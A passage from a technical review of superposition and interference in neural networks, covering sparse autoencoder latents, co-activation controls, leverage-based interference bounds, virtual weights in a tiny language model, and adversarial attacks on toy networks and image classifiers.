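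Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are a by-product of SAE training. They trained TopK SAEs on a billion tokens, removed all directions spanned by the dense latents from the activations, and trained new SAEs on what remained. The new SAEs learned virtually no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents still appeared. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The dense activity therefore comes from the language model.

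Not every dense latent is a feature, however. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. SAE latents cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative, such as a position relative to the middle of a text. Counting latents therefore treats this quantity as two frequent features that almost never fire together. Sun and colleagues also warn that some dense latents may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, and they could explain less than half of the dense latents.

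Dense features violate the assumption that every feature is active with the same small probability p. The proof of Ivanitskiy and colleagues still works if p is the highest activation frequency of any feature. But for 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions and a 1% failure rate, the proof then requires p to be at most about 0.12%, even for a code with negligible coherence. A latent active on 10% of tokens has more than eighty times that frequency.

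The actual harm is probably smaller and more local. A feature that is on for 30% of tokens adds about 84 times as much variance to an overlapping readout as one that is on for 0.25%, so it mainly harms the features whose directions it overlaps. A model could avoid this by reserving dimensions for its dense features, which would take less than 5% of the width for 105 of them. With a random code, the typical interference depends on the total number of active features, not on how the activity is divided among them. If the features are independent, unequal frequencies reduce the variation in that number, because a feature that is nearly always on varies little.

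The same latent can also be far more common in one text than in another. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) describes one latent for Gemma 2 2B that fired at about 5 of the 511 positions in a text, and another that fired at more than 50 in its text. The paper reports differences of several orders of magnitude. A single frequency per feature doesn't capture this variation, even if it is correct.

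### Features that stay on

The theorems treat each input separately, but neighbouring tokens share much of their content. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance of a token's activations. If the activations were random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the preceding 500 would account for only 12%.

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how many consecutive tokens an SAE latent stays active. They tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Pythia-160M, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on WikiText and The Pile, using JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma models and TopK SAEs for the others. In all five models, the median run lengthened with depth, though it levelled off or shortened slightly in the last quarter of the layers.

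A latent that fires often will have longer runs by chance. To check for this, Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the token positions within each text, which preserves how often each latent fires in that text but destroys the order. Shuffling largely removed the growth with depth, so frequency does not explain it.

A random-input guarantee for one token still holds when active sets persist across tokens, because it depends only on how often each active set occurs. But persistence changes how errors are distributed over texts. Suppose a readout fails on 1% of tokens. If failures were independent, almost every text of 1,000 tokens would contain at least one. If active sets lasted for 100 tokens at a time, about 10% of texts would contain a failure, but each failure would last for 100 tokens. Later layers could not correct such an error by comparing neighbouring tokens, because those tokens would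 all have the same error.

### Whether text explores every combination

An SAE with 131,072 latents, of which 128 are active, has about 10⁴³⁹ possible active sets. Any collection of text, including the 90 million texts Peng and colleagues used, can contain only a tiny fraction of these sets. This would be true even if the features were independent, so the small fraction alone is not evidence of structure.

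A model that processes 10¹⁵ tokens in its lifetime encounters at most 10¹⁵ active sets. If the code is independent of the text, the bound for lists then allows nine active features with no errors on any of those tokens in the example with 4,096 neurons and a million features. However, an opponent can write texts that would otherwise never occur.

Peng and colleagues state an explicit assumption about which features fire together. They call a representation K-rich if, for every set of K features, the activation patterns with exactly those features on are so varied that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. Every set of K features must therefore fire together on some input. They prove that the features are unique if the representation is K-rich and the code preserves enough of the length of sparse inputs. Any other exact description must use at least K features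 on some input, and one with fewer features in total must use at least 2K on some input.

This condition is an idealisation that no model with a limited context can strictly satisfy. Such a model has finitely many possible inputs, so it has finitely many patterns, and these lie on finitely many lines. Hierarchical features violate even the basic requirement that every set should occur, because "Hash browns" never appears without "Food". If the 114,762 parent-child pairs are real features of the embedding model, its representation is not K-rich.

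If natural text were rich, the every-input guarantee would also be the appropriate one for it. To prove their lower bound, Garg and colleagues construct an active set in which all the interference has the same sign, and in a K-rich representation that set would occur on some input. If text is not rich, a model may need less width, but the theorem that its features are unique no longer applies.

Weaker assumptions may be enough to identify features. Peng and colleagues' second theorem covers SAEs too small to hold all the features. It assumes that activation values are well spread and that, for any two features, each appears without the other on at least a fixed fraction of the inputs where it appears. They illustrate the second condition with someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and can use one word for both until a tree appears alone. A third theorem allows a parent feature to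 be active whenever any of its children is.

The experiments test consequences of these weaker theorems. For example, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had close matches in every larger SAE. This is evidence that stable features exist, but it does not show that all combinations of them occur in text.

No published study seems to have counted how many distinct active sets occur in a language model. Counting exact repeats would be a poor measure, because a latent close to its threshold may switch on or off for trivial reasons, making two similar sets look different. Small combinations are easier to test. With 16,384 equally common latents, 41 of them active at a time, 100 million tokens would contain about 77% of all possible triples if the latents were independent. A much lower share would show that many combinations are rare or absent in text. For sets of four, the expected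 share is only 0.3%, so counting combinations directly works only up to about three features.

### Separating the model from the SAE

Three kinds of shuffling could isolate different sources of dependence.

- Shuffle each latent's activations across the whole sample, independently of the other latents. This preserves the frequencies and gives the co-activation expected by chance.
- Shuffle each latent separately within each text. This also preserves topics, so any remaining excess in the real data comes from features that fire on the same tokens.
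- Choose two latents and two tokens such that each latent is active on one token and not on the other, with a different token for each latent, and exchange them. Many such exchanges preserve both the frequency of every latent and the number active on every token. This is the right comparison for a TopK SAE.

The permutation tests of Li, Michaud and colleagues answer a different question, namely whether latents that co-occur also have similar directions.

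Shuffling cannot correct for latents that fail to match the model's features. A control SAE with random directions would show how much co-activation arises without any learned features. This control matters because Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A second control would train an SAE on a language model with random weights. Any co-activation there would come from the text and the architecture, not from what the model learned.

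Artificial data make it possible to measure the distortion directly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from known features arranged in a hierarchy. The features' frequencies range from 40% down to 0.05%, and an average of 34 are active at once. It compares each latent with the feature it matches best. A researcher could give the same SAE two versions of the data, one with independent features and one with the hierarchy, and compare how often latents fire together with how often the true features do. The SAE would have introduced any dependence among latents in the first version, while the true dependence missing from the latents in the second would show how much the SAE hides.

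None of these controls recovers features that the SAE leaves out. Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted the SAEs' reconstructions from the activations during long runs of a latent and measured how much similarity between tokens remained. The similarity fell by 44% to 68%, depending on the model and the text. The remaining similarity is in the reconstruction error, which may contain further features with correlations of their own.

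Even accurate pairwise statistics would not determine how many features fire at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) fits an Ising model to on/off latents. An Ising model is the least structured distribution that matches how often each latent fires and how often each pair fires together. It links two latents directly only if they remain dependent once the states of all the others are known, so it can separate direct dependence from dependence that passes through a third latent. It could also serve as a stricter baseline than independence. If tokens with 80 active latents are more common than the fitted model predicts, groups of three or more latents fire together in ways that pairwise statistics do not capture.

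## Measurements of interference in trained language models

Features that fire together disturb a readout only if their directions overlap with it. Measuring interference in a language model therefore requires knowing both the feature directions and which features are active together. The largest survey of released models used only the directions, so it shows how far trained codes depart from the random codes in the theorems, but not how that departure affects interference on ordinary text.

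### How evenly a code shares its space

Take a code of m unit-length directions in d dimensions, and give feature i the best possible linear readout, scaled so that the feature alone has a reading of 1. Then add up the squared overlaps between this readout and the other m − 1 directions. Borobia and colleagues use a classical result for the smallest total any readout can achieve:

1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ = wᵢᵀ(Σ wⱼwⱼᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ, with the sum over all m features.

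The number hᵢ is the feature's leverage, the share of a dimension that it has to itself. In a code with 16 features per dimension, the average leverage is 1/16. A feature with that leverage has a total squared overlap of 15, and a feature with half that leverage has a total of 31.

Uneven leverage always raises the average interference, because it adds more interference to features with low leverage than it removes from features with high leverage. The average reaches its minimum, m/d − 1, only when every feature has the same leverage. Borobia and colleagues divide each code's average by this minimum.

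Random codes almost reach the floor, with ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005 for the seven drawn. So a ratio near 1 is no more evidence of learning here than in the small networks, and it doesn't show that the features are readable either. A code that used each of d orthogonal directions for 16 features would reach the floor exactly, yet no decoder could tell apart the 16 features that share a direction.

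### Forty released matrices

Borobia and colleagues computed the ratio for 40 published matrices. Twenty-four are SAE decoders, whose columns are the latents' directions. The other 16 come from the MLP layers of LFM2.5-350M, a model that mixes convolution and attention. The columns of these matrices are the output directions of individual neurons.

| SAEs trained on | Width d | Latents per dimension | Ratio to the floor |
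|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen models (11 SAEs) | 2,048 or 4,096 | 16 | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |
| Pythia-160m (3 SAEs) | 768 | 5.3 to 85.3 | 1.0674 to 1.0749 |
| SmolLM2-135M (10 SAEs) | 576 | 64 | 1.0105 to 1.1351 |
| SmolLM2-135M with random weights (10 SAEs, as a control) | 576 | 64 | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |

All 40 matrices, including those from the MLP layers, had a higher ratio than a random code of the same shape, but even the largest excess is modest. A ratio of 1.2018 means 20% more squared interference, so the typical interference is about 10% larger. A random code with the same number of features would show this much interference if it had about 3,440 dimensions instead of 4,096.

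To test whether the excess was a by-product of SAE training, Borobia and colleagues compared two SAE collections released by the research group EleutherAI. One was trained on SmolLM2-135M and the other on a copy of the model with random weights, with the same recipe, data and layers. The SAEs for the random copy were close to the floor in all ten layers, so most of the excess comes from what the language model learned. Training had moved those SAEs at least somewhat, so they weren't near the floor simply because they had kept their random starting directions. Their leverage varied by 6% to 8% around its mean, compared with 0.7% for a random code. The evidence comes from a single pair of models.

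The layer affects the ratio more than the size of the SAE does. In Qwen3-8B, the ratio was 1.2018 at layer 17 and 1.0178 at layer 30, the deepest one measured. In Pythia-160m, it hardly changed across SAE sizes from about 4,000 to 65,536 latents.

The ratio has two weaknesses as a measure of interference. Latents that never fire still have directions, so they affect the leverage of all the others. The ratio also counts every pair of features equally, whether or not they ever fire together. A code could depart from the floor because related words are placed close together and their overlap is useful, or merely because some features are crowded together, and the directions alone are not enough to tell which.

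### Worst-case thresholds and latents in use

Leverage also limits the every-input guarantee. A feature's collision frontier, beyond which no weighted sum with a threshold can detect it on all inputs, depends on how cheaply the other directions can reproduce its own. If wᵢ = Σ zⱼwⱼ, the smallest possible sum of squared coefficients is hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). The coefficients' absolute values then sum to at most √(m − 1) times the square root of that number, so

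κᵢ ≤ 1 + √((m − 1)hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)).

Borobia and colleagues prove this for hᵢ up to 1/2, where no coefficient can exceed the permitted size of 1. A single feature with low leverage determines a number of active features at which the guarantee must fail.

For the 40 matrices, this threshold ranged from 13 to 45 active features. Each matrix's threshold was 4 to 40 features lower than that of a random code of the same shape. Borobia and colleagues conclude that a released dictionary has an undetectable feature at a number of active features where the random code is still safe. The bound doesn't prove this, because it guarantees failure above the threshold but not success below it. For their small random codes, with 400 neurons and 800 features, the bound is about 29, but the measured frontier was 8.9. The worst-case limits of the released matrices are probably also well below their thresholds.

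The Qwen SAEs normally use 50 active latents per token and the others use 64. Borobia and colleagues also apply 64 to the MLP matrices, although an ordinary MLP has no such setting. All 24 SAEs therefore exceed their worst-case limits, and most random codes of the same shapes would exceed theirs too. With even leverage, the bound is close to 1 + √d, or about 25 for 576 dimensions, 47 for 2,048 and 67 for 4,096. Only the last exceeds the number of latents in use.

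An SAE that exceeds such a limit may still work on ordinary text. The limit applies to the worst feature, and other features may have higher limits. Even for the worst feature, exceeding the limit means only that there is some list of at most d + 2 inputs on which every weighted sum with a threshold makes at least one error. For a Qwen SAE with 2,048 dimensions and 32,768 latents, the list has at most 2,050 inputs, while there are about 10¹⁶¹ ways to choose 50 active latents. Natural text may never produce any of the inputs on the list.

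We also can't assume that interference is harmless on ordinary text. The formula of Li, Jiang and colleagues for the best common threshold assumes on/off features with random directions and a uniformly random active set. It gives a limit of about 70 active features for the largest Qwen SAEs, 38 for those with 2,048 dimensions, and 12 for the SmolLM2 SAEs. Most of these SAEs therefore use more latents than a one-step readout could identify without error even on random inputs. They can still be useful, since their latents vary in strength and a small error in a weak latent matters little. Their codes may also suit natural active sets better than random ones, but testing this requires measuring interference on real activations.

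### Interference between latents on text

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* comes closest to such a measurement. It uses SAEs with 16,384 latents, about 40 of them active per token, trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. An SAE's output is the sum of its active latents' contributions. The squared length of this sum equals the sum of the squared contributions plus a cross term for every pair:

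2⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩zᵢzⱼ,

where zᵢ is the strength with which latent i fires. A positive cross term lengthens the output and a negative one shortens it.

In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights, the absolute values of the cross terms added up to roughly 40–50% of the output's squared length, and positive terms exceeded negative ones by about 15–25% of the squared length. Random directions could produce a total this large. For 40 equally strong latents with random directions in 768 dimensions, the absolute values would add up to about 110%, or less if a few latents dominated. But the positive and negative terms would cancel on average, so the surplus of positive terms shows that latents that fire together tend to point in similar directions. The networks trained on words in Wikipedia showed the same pattern.

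This surplus does not necessarily disturb the readouts, because the interference in a latent's reading depends on the overlap between its encoder direction and the other latents' decoder directions. Among pairs that often fired together strongly, decoder directions tended to overlap positively, but the SAE's encoder–decoder overlaps stayed close to zero, so these latents barely affected each other's readings.

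The SAE handled interference differently when its encoder had to use the same unit-length directions as its decoder. Without a bias, it learned nearly orthogonal directions for latents that often fired together, and its positive and negative cross terms largely cancelled. With a bias, each latent's learned bias closely matched the value needed to cancel the average interference on tokens where that latent was active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' proof also uses the bias to subtract average interference, but it takes the average over all inputs.

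Overlap across the whole dictionary rose during training, while interference weighted by how the latents fired fell from an early peak. Training separated the directions that were used together and left the others overlapping.

These numbers therefore partly measure the SAE, so a single dictionary is not enough to determine a language model's interference. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports a similar effect in vision models. An SAE that chooses its latents one at a time, each based on what remains unexplained, learned directions with much more overlap than standard SAEs did. It could tolerate this overlap because closely aligned latents did not fire on the same input.

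### Interference weights

Interference can also be defined by its effect on the model's predictions. If one feature writes into a layer along one direction and a later component reads along another, the inner product of the two directions acts as a weight from the feature to that component. These inner products are called virtual weights because the model does not store them individually. In a narrow layer, many of them must be nonzero, even where the connection does not help reduce the training loss.

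*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, considers two definitions of these unwanted connections. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and the value it would ideally have if the features did not have to share dimensions. Under the second, a weight is interference if deleting it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

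Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a small network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training the interference became more regular, but it still differed between the copies. In another experiment, the features were split into two groups, and features from different groups were never active together. Weights between the groups varied more than weights within them and included very large negative values, so much of the overlap was where it could do no harm. Olah and colleagues stress that they have low confidence in all these findings.

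In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same effect in a single-layer language model with a width of 256 and about 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with 4,096 learned features plus a correction for what those features miss, and wrote out all 331 million virtual weights among tokens, positions, features and outputs.

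They score each weight in two ways. Its *effectiveness* is roughly how much deleting it would change the model's predicted probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to a candidate next token, this is

½ w² × average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability the model gives that token. A large weight towards a token that the model considers almost impossible therefore has little effect. The *helpfulness* of a weight is the average rise in the loss when it is deleted, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

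The token "IN" is a typical example. Its largest direct weight to an output promotes the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. But because other parts of the model counteract it, it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token.

The same happens when the model predicts the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE" after "IN". The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". Each path is wrong about a different token, but all three also give a fairly high score to "E", so "E" has the highest total. Interference behaves this way when its terms are unrelated, although one word is not enough to show that this is typical.

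Turner and colleagues deleted virtual weights in increasing order of effectiveness and measured the loss on held-out text. The loss before deletion was 3.38 nats.

| Share of virtual weights deleted | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

An increase of 0.011 nats means that the probability of the correct next token falls by about 1% on average. Most virtual weights therefore have little effect on the predictions. When Turner and colleagues deleted the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones, the loss rose much more, so the size of an overlap predicts its importance poorly.

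These deletions removed helpful weights as well as harmful ones. Measuring the helpfulness of every weight would have taken too much computation, so Turner and colleagues estimated it for a random sample of 7,765. About 48% were helpful on average, 13% had no effect and the rest were harmful, though many of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The helpful effects totaled about 13 times the harmful ones. In each family of weights, the most helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful weight in a second sample.

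If the random sample is representative and the effects are additive, harmful weights raise this model's loss by about half a nat in total and helpful ones lower it by about six. The model's loss is 4.94 nats below that of uniform guessing, so these figures are plausible in size. They are rough, though, because fewer than 200 weights account for 90% of the helpful total, and weights interact when many are deleted together.

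Training has therefore kept the harmful connections away from the places where they would change predictions most, although interference still does some harm. A random code chosen independently of the text could not do this. The output layer also limits the harm, because tokens there share a fixed total probability and an error on an implausible token has little effect. A neuron with a fixed threshold in the middle of a deep network does not have this protection.

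In larger models, some overlaps between features are never used. Turner and colleagues describe earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the two features joined by a virtual weight often did not fire together even once across millions of tokens.

### Overlaps that recur in different models

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, compared SAE latents from GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M. They found 459,229 pairs of latents whose directions had a cosine above 0.4 but whose written descriptions were dissimilar, and for which the other model had a pair with descriptions similar to theirs. If overlaps between unrelated features were accidents of training, two separately trained language models should not share them.

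Random directions would not produce such overlaps. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, a cosine of 0.4 between two random directions is nine standard deviations from zero, so we would expect none that large among half a billion pairs.

The pairs may be more related than their descriptions suggest. Two language models checked them for indirect associations, and at least one found a plausible association in 27.7% of cases. In a separate test, a language model had to choose the more closely related of two pairs with equally dissimilar descriptions. It chose the pair with the larger overlap 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the overlap therefore seems to reflect weak associations in text, such as a possible link between Beethoven and expressions of suffering.

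On a conference slide, Gong and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models is not random. The large overlaps support this claim as it applies to directions. The agreement between models is harder to judge because each SAE has hundreds of millions of pairs and automatic descriptions are imprecise, so many matches could arise by chance. A useful control would shuffle the descriptions in one model and count the matches again. When Gong and colleagues tested whether the shared pairs also influenced larger models, the results were mixed and depended on the type of feature.

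A recurring overlap may also be harmless. Two models trained on similar text could both place a pair of features close together because the features never co-occur, and a suitable threshold can then separate them.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the interference each readout receives on natural text with what the same code would produce on random or worst-case active sets. The comparison needs no new theory. For each token, one would calculate the interference in every readout, weighting each active latent by its strength, and divide it by the feature's usual reading when the feature is on. One would then repeat the calculation for random and worst-case active sets.

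- **Shuffled sets.** Exchange latents between tokens as in the control for TopK SAEs, which preserves every latent's frequency and the number active on every token, and let each latent carry its strength with it.
- **The worst set.** For each readout, turn on the k other latents that raise its reading most, at typical strengths, or those that lower it most if its own feature is on.

For 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, with 41 on/off features active, interference should be about 0.13 on a typical shuffled set and about 2.6 on the worst set, twenty times as much. With a gap this large, even a rough measurement would show where interference on natural text falls between the two values, or whether it is lower than on shuffled sets.

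The measurement should record the whole distribution, not just the average, as well as the readout closest to its threshold on each token. For each feature, it should also separate the tokens where the feature is on from those where it is off.

Choosing the readout is harder. An SAE's encoder has learned to suppress interference on this kind of text, so low values measured with it might be due more to the SAE than to the language model. The weights of neurons in the next layer would be a better test, because the model itself uses them. The part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct also contributes to these neurons' input and would need a separate entry.

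The model of Turner and colleagues allows part of the problem to be studied without SAEs. Each of its attention heads sums contributions from up to 1,024 tokens, and some of its virtual weights connect those tokens directly to the output, so both ends of these weights are known exactly. Swapping tokens between texts while keeping the attention weights fixed would show whether the contributions of tokens that occur together in real text cancel better or worse than those of randomly selected tokens.

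## Experiments with inputs chosen to cause errors

The proofs that cover every sparse input let an opponent choose any set of at most k features. Such a set can cause an error only if some image or text activates those features together. For example, if every text that activates "Hash browns" also activates "Food", no input can produce a harmful set that contains "Hash browns" without "Food".

An adversarial attack searches the inputs directly for a small change that should not affect the correct answer but changes the network's answer. A successful attack shows that the network can reach a state that it misreads. It does not by itself show that interference caused the error, or that the state came from at most k active features.

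### Attacks on a network with known features

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a task whose correct answer can be computed for any input. The input contains evidence for m classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. Most input numbers are zero, and the rest lie between 0 and 1. One linear layer compresses the input into d dimensions, and another reads out a score for each class. An attack succeeds if it changes the network's answer while the correct answer, recomputed from the altered input, stays the same.

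Let vⱼ be the direction that stores input j, and let wₛ and wₜ be the readout directions of the original class and the class the attack aims for. Changing each input by δⱼ raises the second score relative to the first by

Σ δⱼ⟨vⱼ, wₜ − wₛ⟩.

If the sum of the squared changes is limited, the best attack makes each δⱼ proportional to the inner product of direction j with wₜ − wₛ. It therefore also changes the evidence for unrelated classes whose directions overlap with wₜ − wₛ. For example, three classes could have directions in a plane, with the first two at right angles and the third halfway between them. An attack from class 1 to class 2 then doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If the third direction is instead halfway between class 1's direction and the negative of class 2's, the coherence is the same, but the attack changes the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for class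 1 or class 2.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with attacks found by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss most while staying within a permitted distance of the original input. The cosine similarity between the predicted and PGD attacks was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions gave a similarity of about zero. Adding a ReLU to the readout hardly changed the result.

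This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In a linear network, the predicted attack is the gradient of the score difference, which is what PGD follows, so the two should agree even without superposition. The stronger evidence comes from varying the compression. When d = m, the network stored the classes at right angles and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. With more classes than dimensions, Stevinson and colleagues found the following accuracy under attack:

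| Width of the layer | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| d = 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Moving along a row also adds classes, which could make the task harder, but this does not explain most of the drop. Five classes in five dimensions gave 92.0%, while four and six classes in two dimensions gave 75.8% and 31.0%, so compression is enough to create vulnerability in this task.

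### Many small changes instead of k active features

The toy network's inputs are its features, so an attacker can choose any combination of them. The experiment shows what an attacker could do with full control over the features, but not whether an attacker could get that control through images or text.

The attacker also differs from the opponent in the proofs. That opponent turns on at most k features, each by up to 1. A PGD attack can change every feature slightly. Suppose the total size of the changes, √(Σδⱼ²), is at most ε. The interference in readout i is then at most

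ε√(Σ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²), which is about ε√(m/d) for a random code.

In the example with 4,096 neurons and a million features, √(m/d) is about 15.6, so a total change of 0.032 is enough to shift a reading by 1/2 if features can change in both directions. The typical change to a single feature is about 0.00003. The sparse opponent needed eight fully active features, a total change of √8, or about 2.8.

Theorems that assume at most k active features do not cover this attack, because it makes almost all the features slightly active. A better decoder would not help, because for a random code the small changes add up to a shift of the state by almost exactly ½wᵢ, which is the shift that feature i would cause if it were half on. The vulnerability depends on the number of features per dimension, whereas the limits for sparse inputs depend on m only through its logarithm.

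### Attacks that carry over to another network

An attacker who needs to know a network's code is less of a threat if every training run produces a different code. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by attacking one network and applying the same input changes to another network trained from a different random start. They used 45 pairs of networks for each of three kinds of training data.

When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their classes differently and only 5% of the attacks transferred between networks. When inputs came in pairs that were active together, 33% transferred. When neighbouring classes in a circle tended to be active together, different networks learned almost the same arrangement and 98% of the attacks transferred. Rotating all the storage and readout directions together does not change the best attack, because it preserves their inner products.

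These results bear on the fixed-set guarantee, which assumes that the opponent chooses the features before the code is drawn at random. With independent inputs, retraining worked somewhat like drawing a new code, and most attacks on the old code failed on the new one. With strongly correlated inputs, the data largely determined the code, so retraining gave little protection. In that case, an attacker could use a substitute network to prepare an attack without seeing the target's weights.

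### Image classifiers

In an image classifier, the attacker controls the pixels, which affect the features through many layers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer of d dimensions just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they calculated two profiles over the classes other than the original and new answers. The first lists the overlap of each class's direction with wₜ − wₛ. The second estimates how much the pixel changes raise or lower each class's score.

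The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The attack changes each pixel value by at most 2/255 of its range.

| Dimensions d | Mean absolute cosine between class directions | Correlation between the profiles | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
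| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

As the layer widened, the correlation also fell on CIFAR-100 (from 0.61 to 0.34), on Tiny ImageNet (from 0.52 to 0.33), and in two other network architectures. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay confined the activations to fewer effective dimensions and raised the correlation on CIFAR-10 from 0.14 to 0.79.

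Part of the correlation follows from how the profiles are defined. The effect of a pixel change on a class score is approximately the inner product of that class's direction with the change it causes in the narrow layer. The two profiles therefore agree whenever the attack moves the layer's state mainly along wₜ − wₛ. In two dimensions, the attack has few other directions to move it in. In ten dimensions, the class directions can spread out evenly, with a cosine of −1/9 between each pair, and the overlaps then don't predict any differences among the other classes.

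The last column matters more for guarantees. Widening the layer cut the overlap between class directions to a fifth, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. The attack still changed the answer for about 80% to 85% of the images the network had classified correctly. Stevinson and colleagues take the flat accuracy as evidence that the vulnerability does not come from reduced capacity. The result also shows that interference in the final layer shapes the attacks but is not necessary for them to succeed. Features in earlier layers may interfere, but the experiment did not measure them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

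Some other causes involve no interference. Suppose a single feature adds up the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image with weights of equal size. If every number changes by the same amount, choosing the signs of the changes to match the weights shifts the reading √3,072, or about 55, times as far as choosing them at random typically does. This is the same contrast as between k and √k, but with only one feature. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri prove that ReLU networks with random weights, which have no training and so no learned code, also have adversarial examples, because they behave locally much like random linear functions.

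*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the attacks to patterns in the data that predict the correct class but are easily destroyed by small changes. If an attack adds such a pattern, the corresponding feature is present, so a readout that detects it is not making an error due to interference.

### What robustness training changes

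If interference makes networks vulnerable, training them to resist attacks might reduce the interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using toy autoencoders with 100 features and 20 neurons. They first varied how often each feature was on, from always to 10% of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability to an attack 10% as large as the average input length, as the √(m/d) estimate predicts. Vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs, whose interference the ReLU can remove.

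Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, so Gorton and Lewis ran a second experiment that kept the data the same and trained networks on equal parts clean and attacked inputs. This training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap was twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Many robust networks resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number.

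Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, attributes the reduction in superposition to the loss of fragile features. In the same kind of toy network, robustness training made the network drop more features at all four sparsity levels tested. Elimadi then multiplied 30 features by 6, labelling them robust, and the other 70 by 0.2, labelling them non-robust. The robustly trained network dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity level, even where ordinary training kept all 100.

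This result follows partly from the experiment's design. The attack's size was 10% of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 here, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attack can therefore erase or imitate a weak feature. A network with a separate neuron for every feature might also stop representing weak features. Repeating the experiment with 100 neurons would show how much of the effect depends on interference.

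Dropping features protects more against an opponent who makes many small changes than against a sparse one. Going from m = 100 features to 30 in d = 20 dimensions lowers √(m/d) from 2.2 to 1.2, which nearly halves the effect of many small changes. The width needed against a sparse opponent depends mainly on k, so reducing m helps less.

The evidence from larger networks conflicts. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ResNet-18 image classifiers and found lower reconstruction errors for the more robust ones, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured how evenly activity was spread over an SAE's latents. Their count of effective features equals n if n latents share the activity equally.

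Robustness training lowered the number of effective features by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes, but as much as doubled it on tasks with two. The number fell in networks with 8 hidden units and rose in those with 512. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep ones. A network can therefore become more robust while using more effective features. But this number does not measure how much the features overlap, so Bereska and colleagues have not shown that interference increased. A network with better-arranged feature directions could represent more features with less harm from interference.

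### How many features an attack turns on

Gorton and Lewis also counted active latents in ResNet-18 on 100,000 images. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 latents on average, and a PGD attack raised this to 351. A weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128. In the previous stage, the PGD attack raised the count from 73 to 101.

If the latents are close to the network's features, the stronger attack makes the input much less sparse rather than finding a bad set of the usual size. A guarantee for every set of up to 126 active features would therefore not cover this input. With a random code, covering the larger number of active features would take 2.8 times the width under a fixed-set guarantee and 7.8 times under an every-input guarantee. Some of the additional latents may come from the SAE, which has to reconstruct activations unlike those of ordinary images.

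Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to produce images outside the range of natural data, because natural images do not combine features in the ways that the attacks use to exploit interference. Someone can construct the attacked images, but they may almost never occur naturally. A random-input guarantee for natural images can therefore still hold when an attack succeeds.

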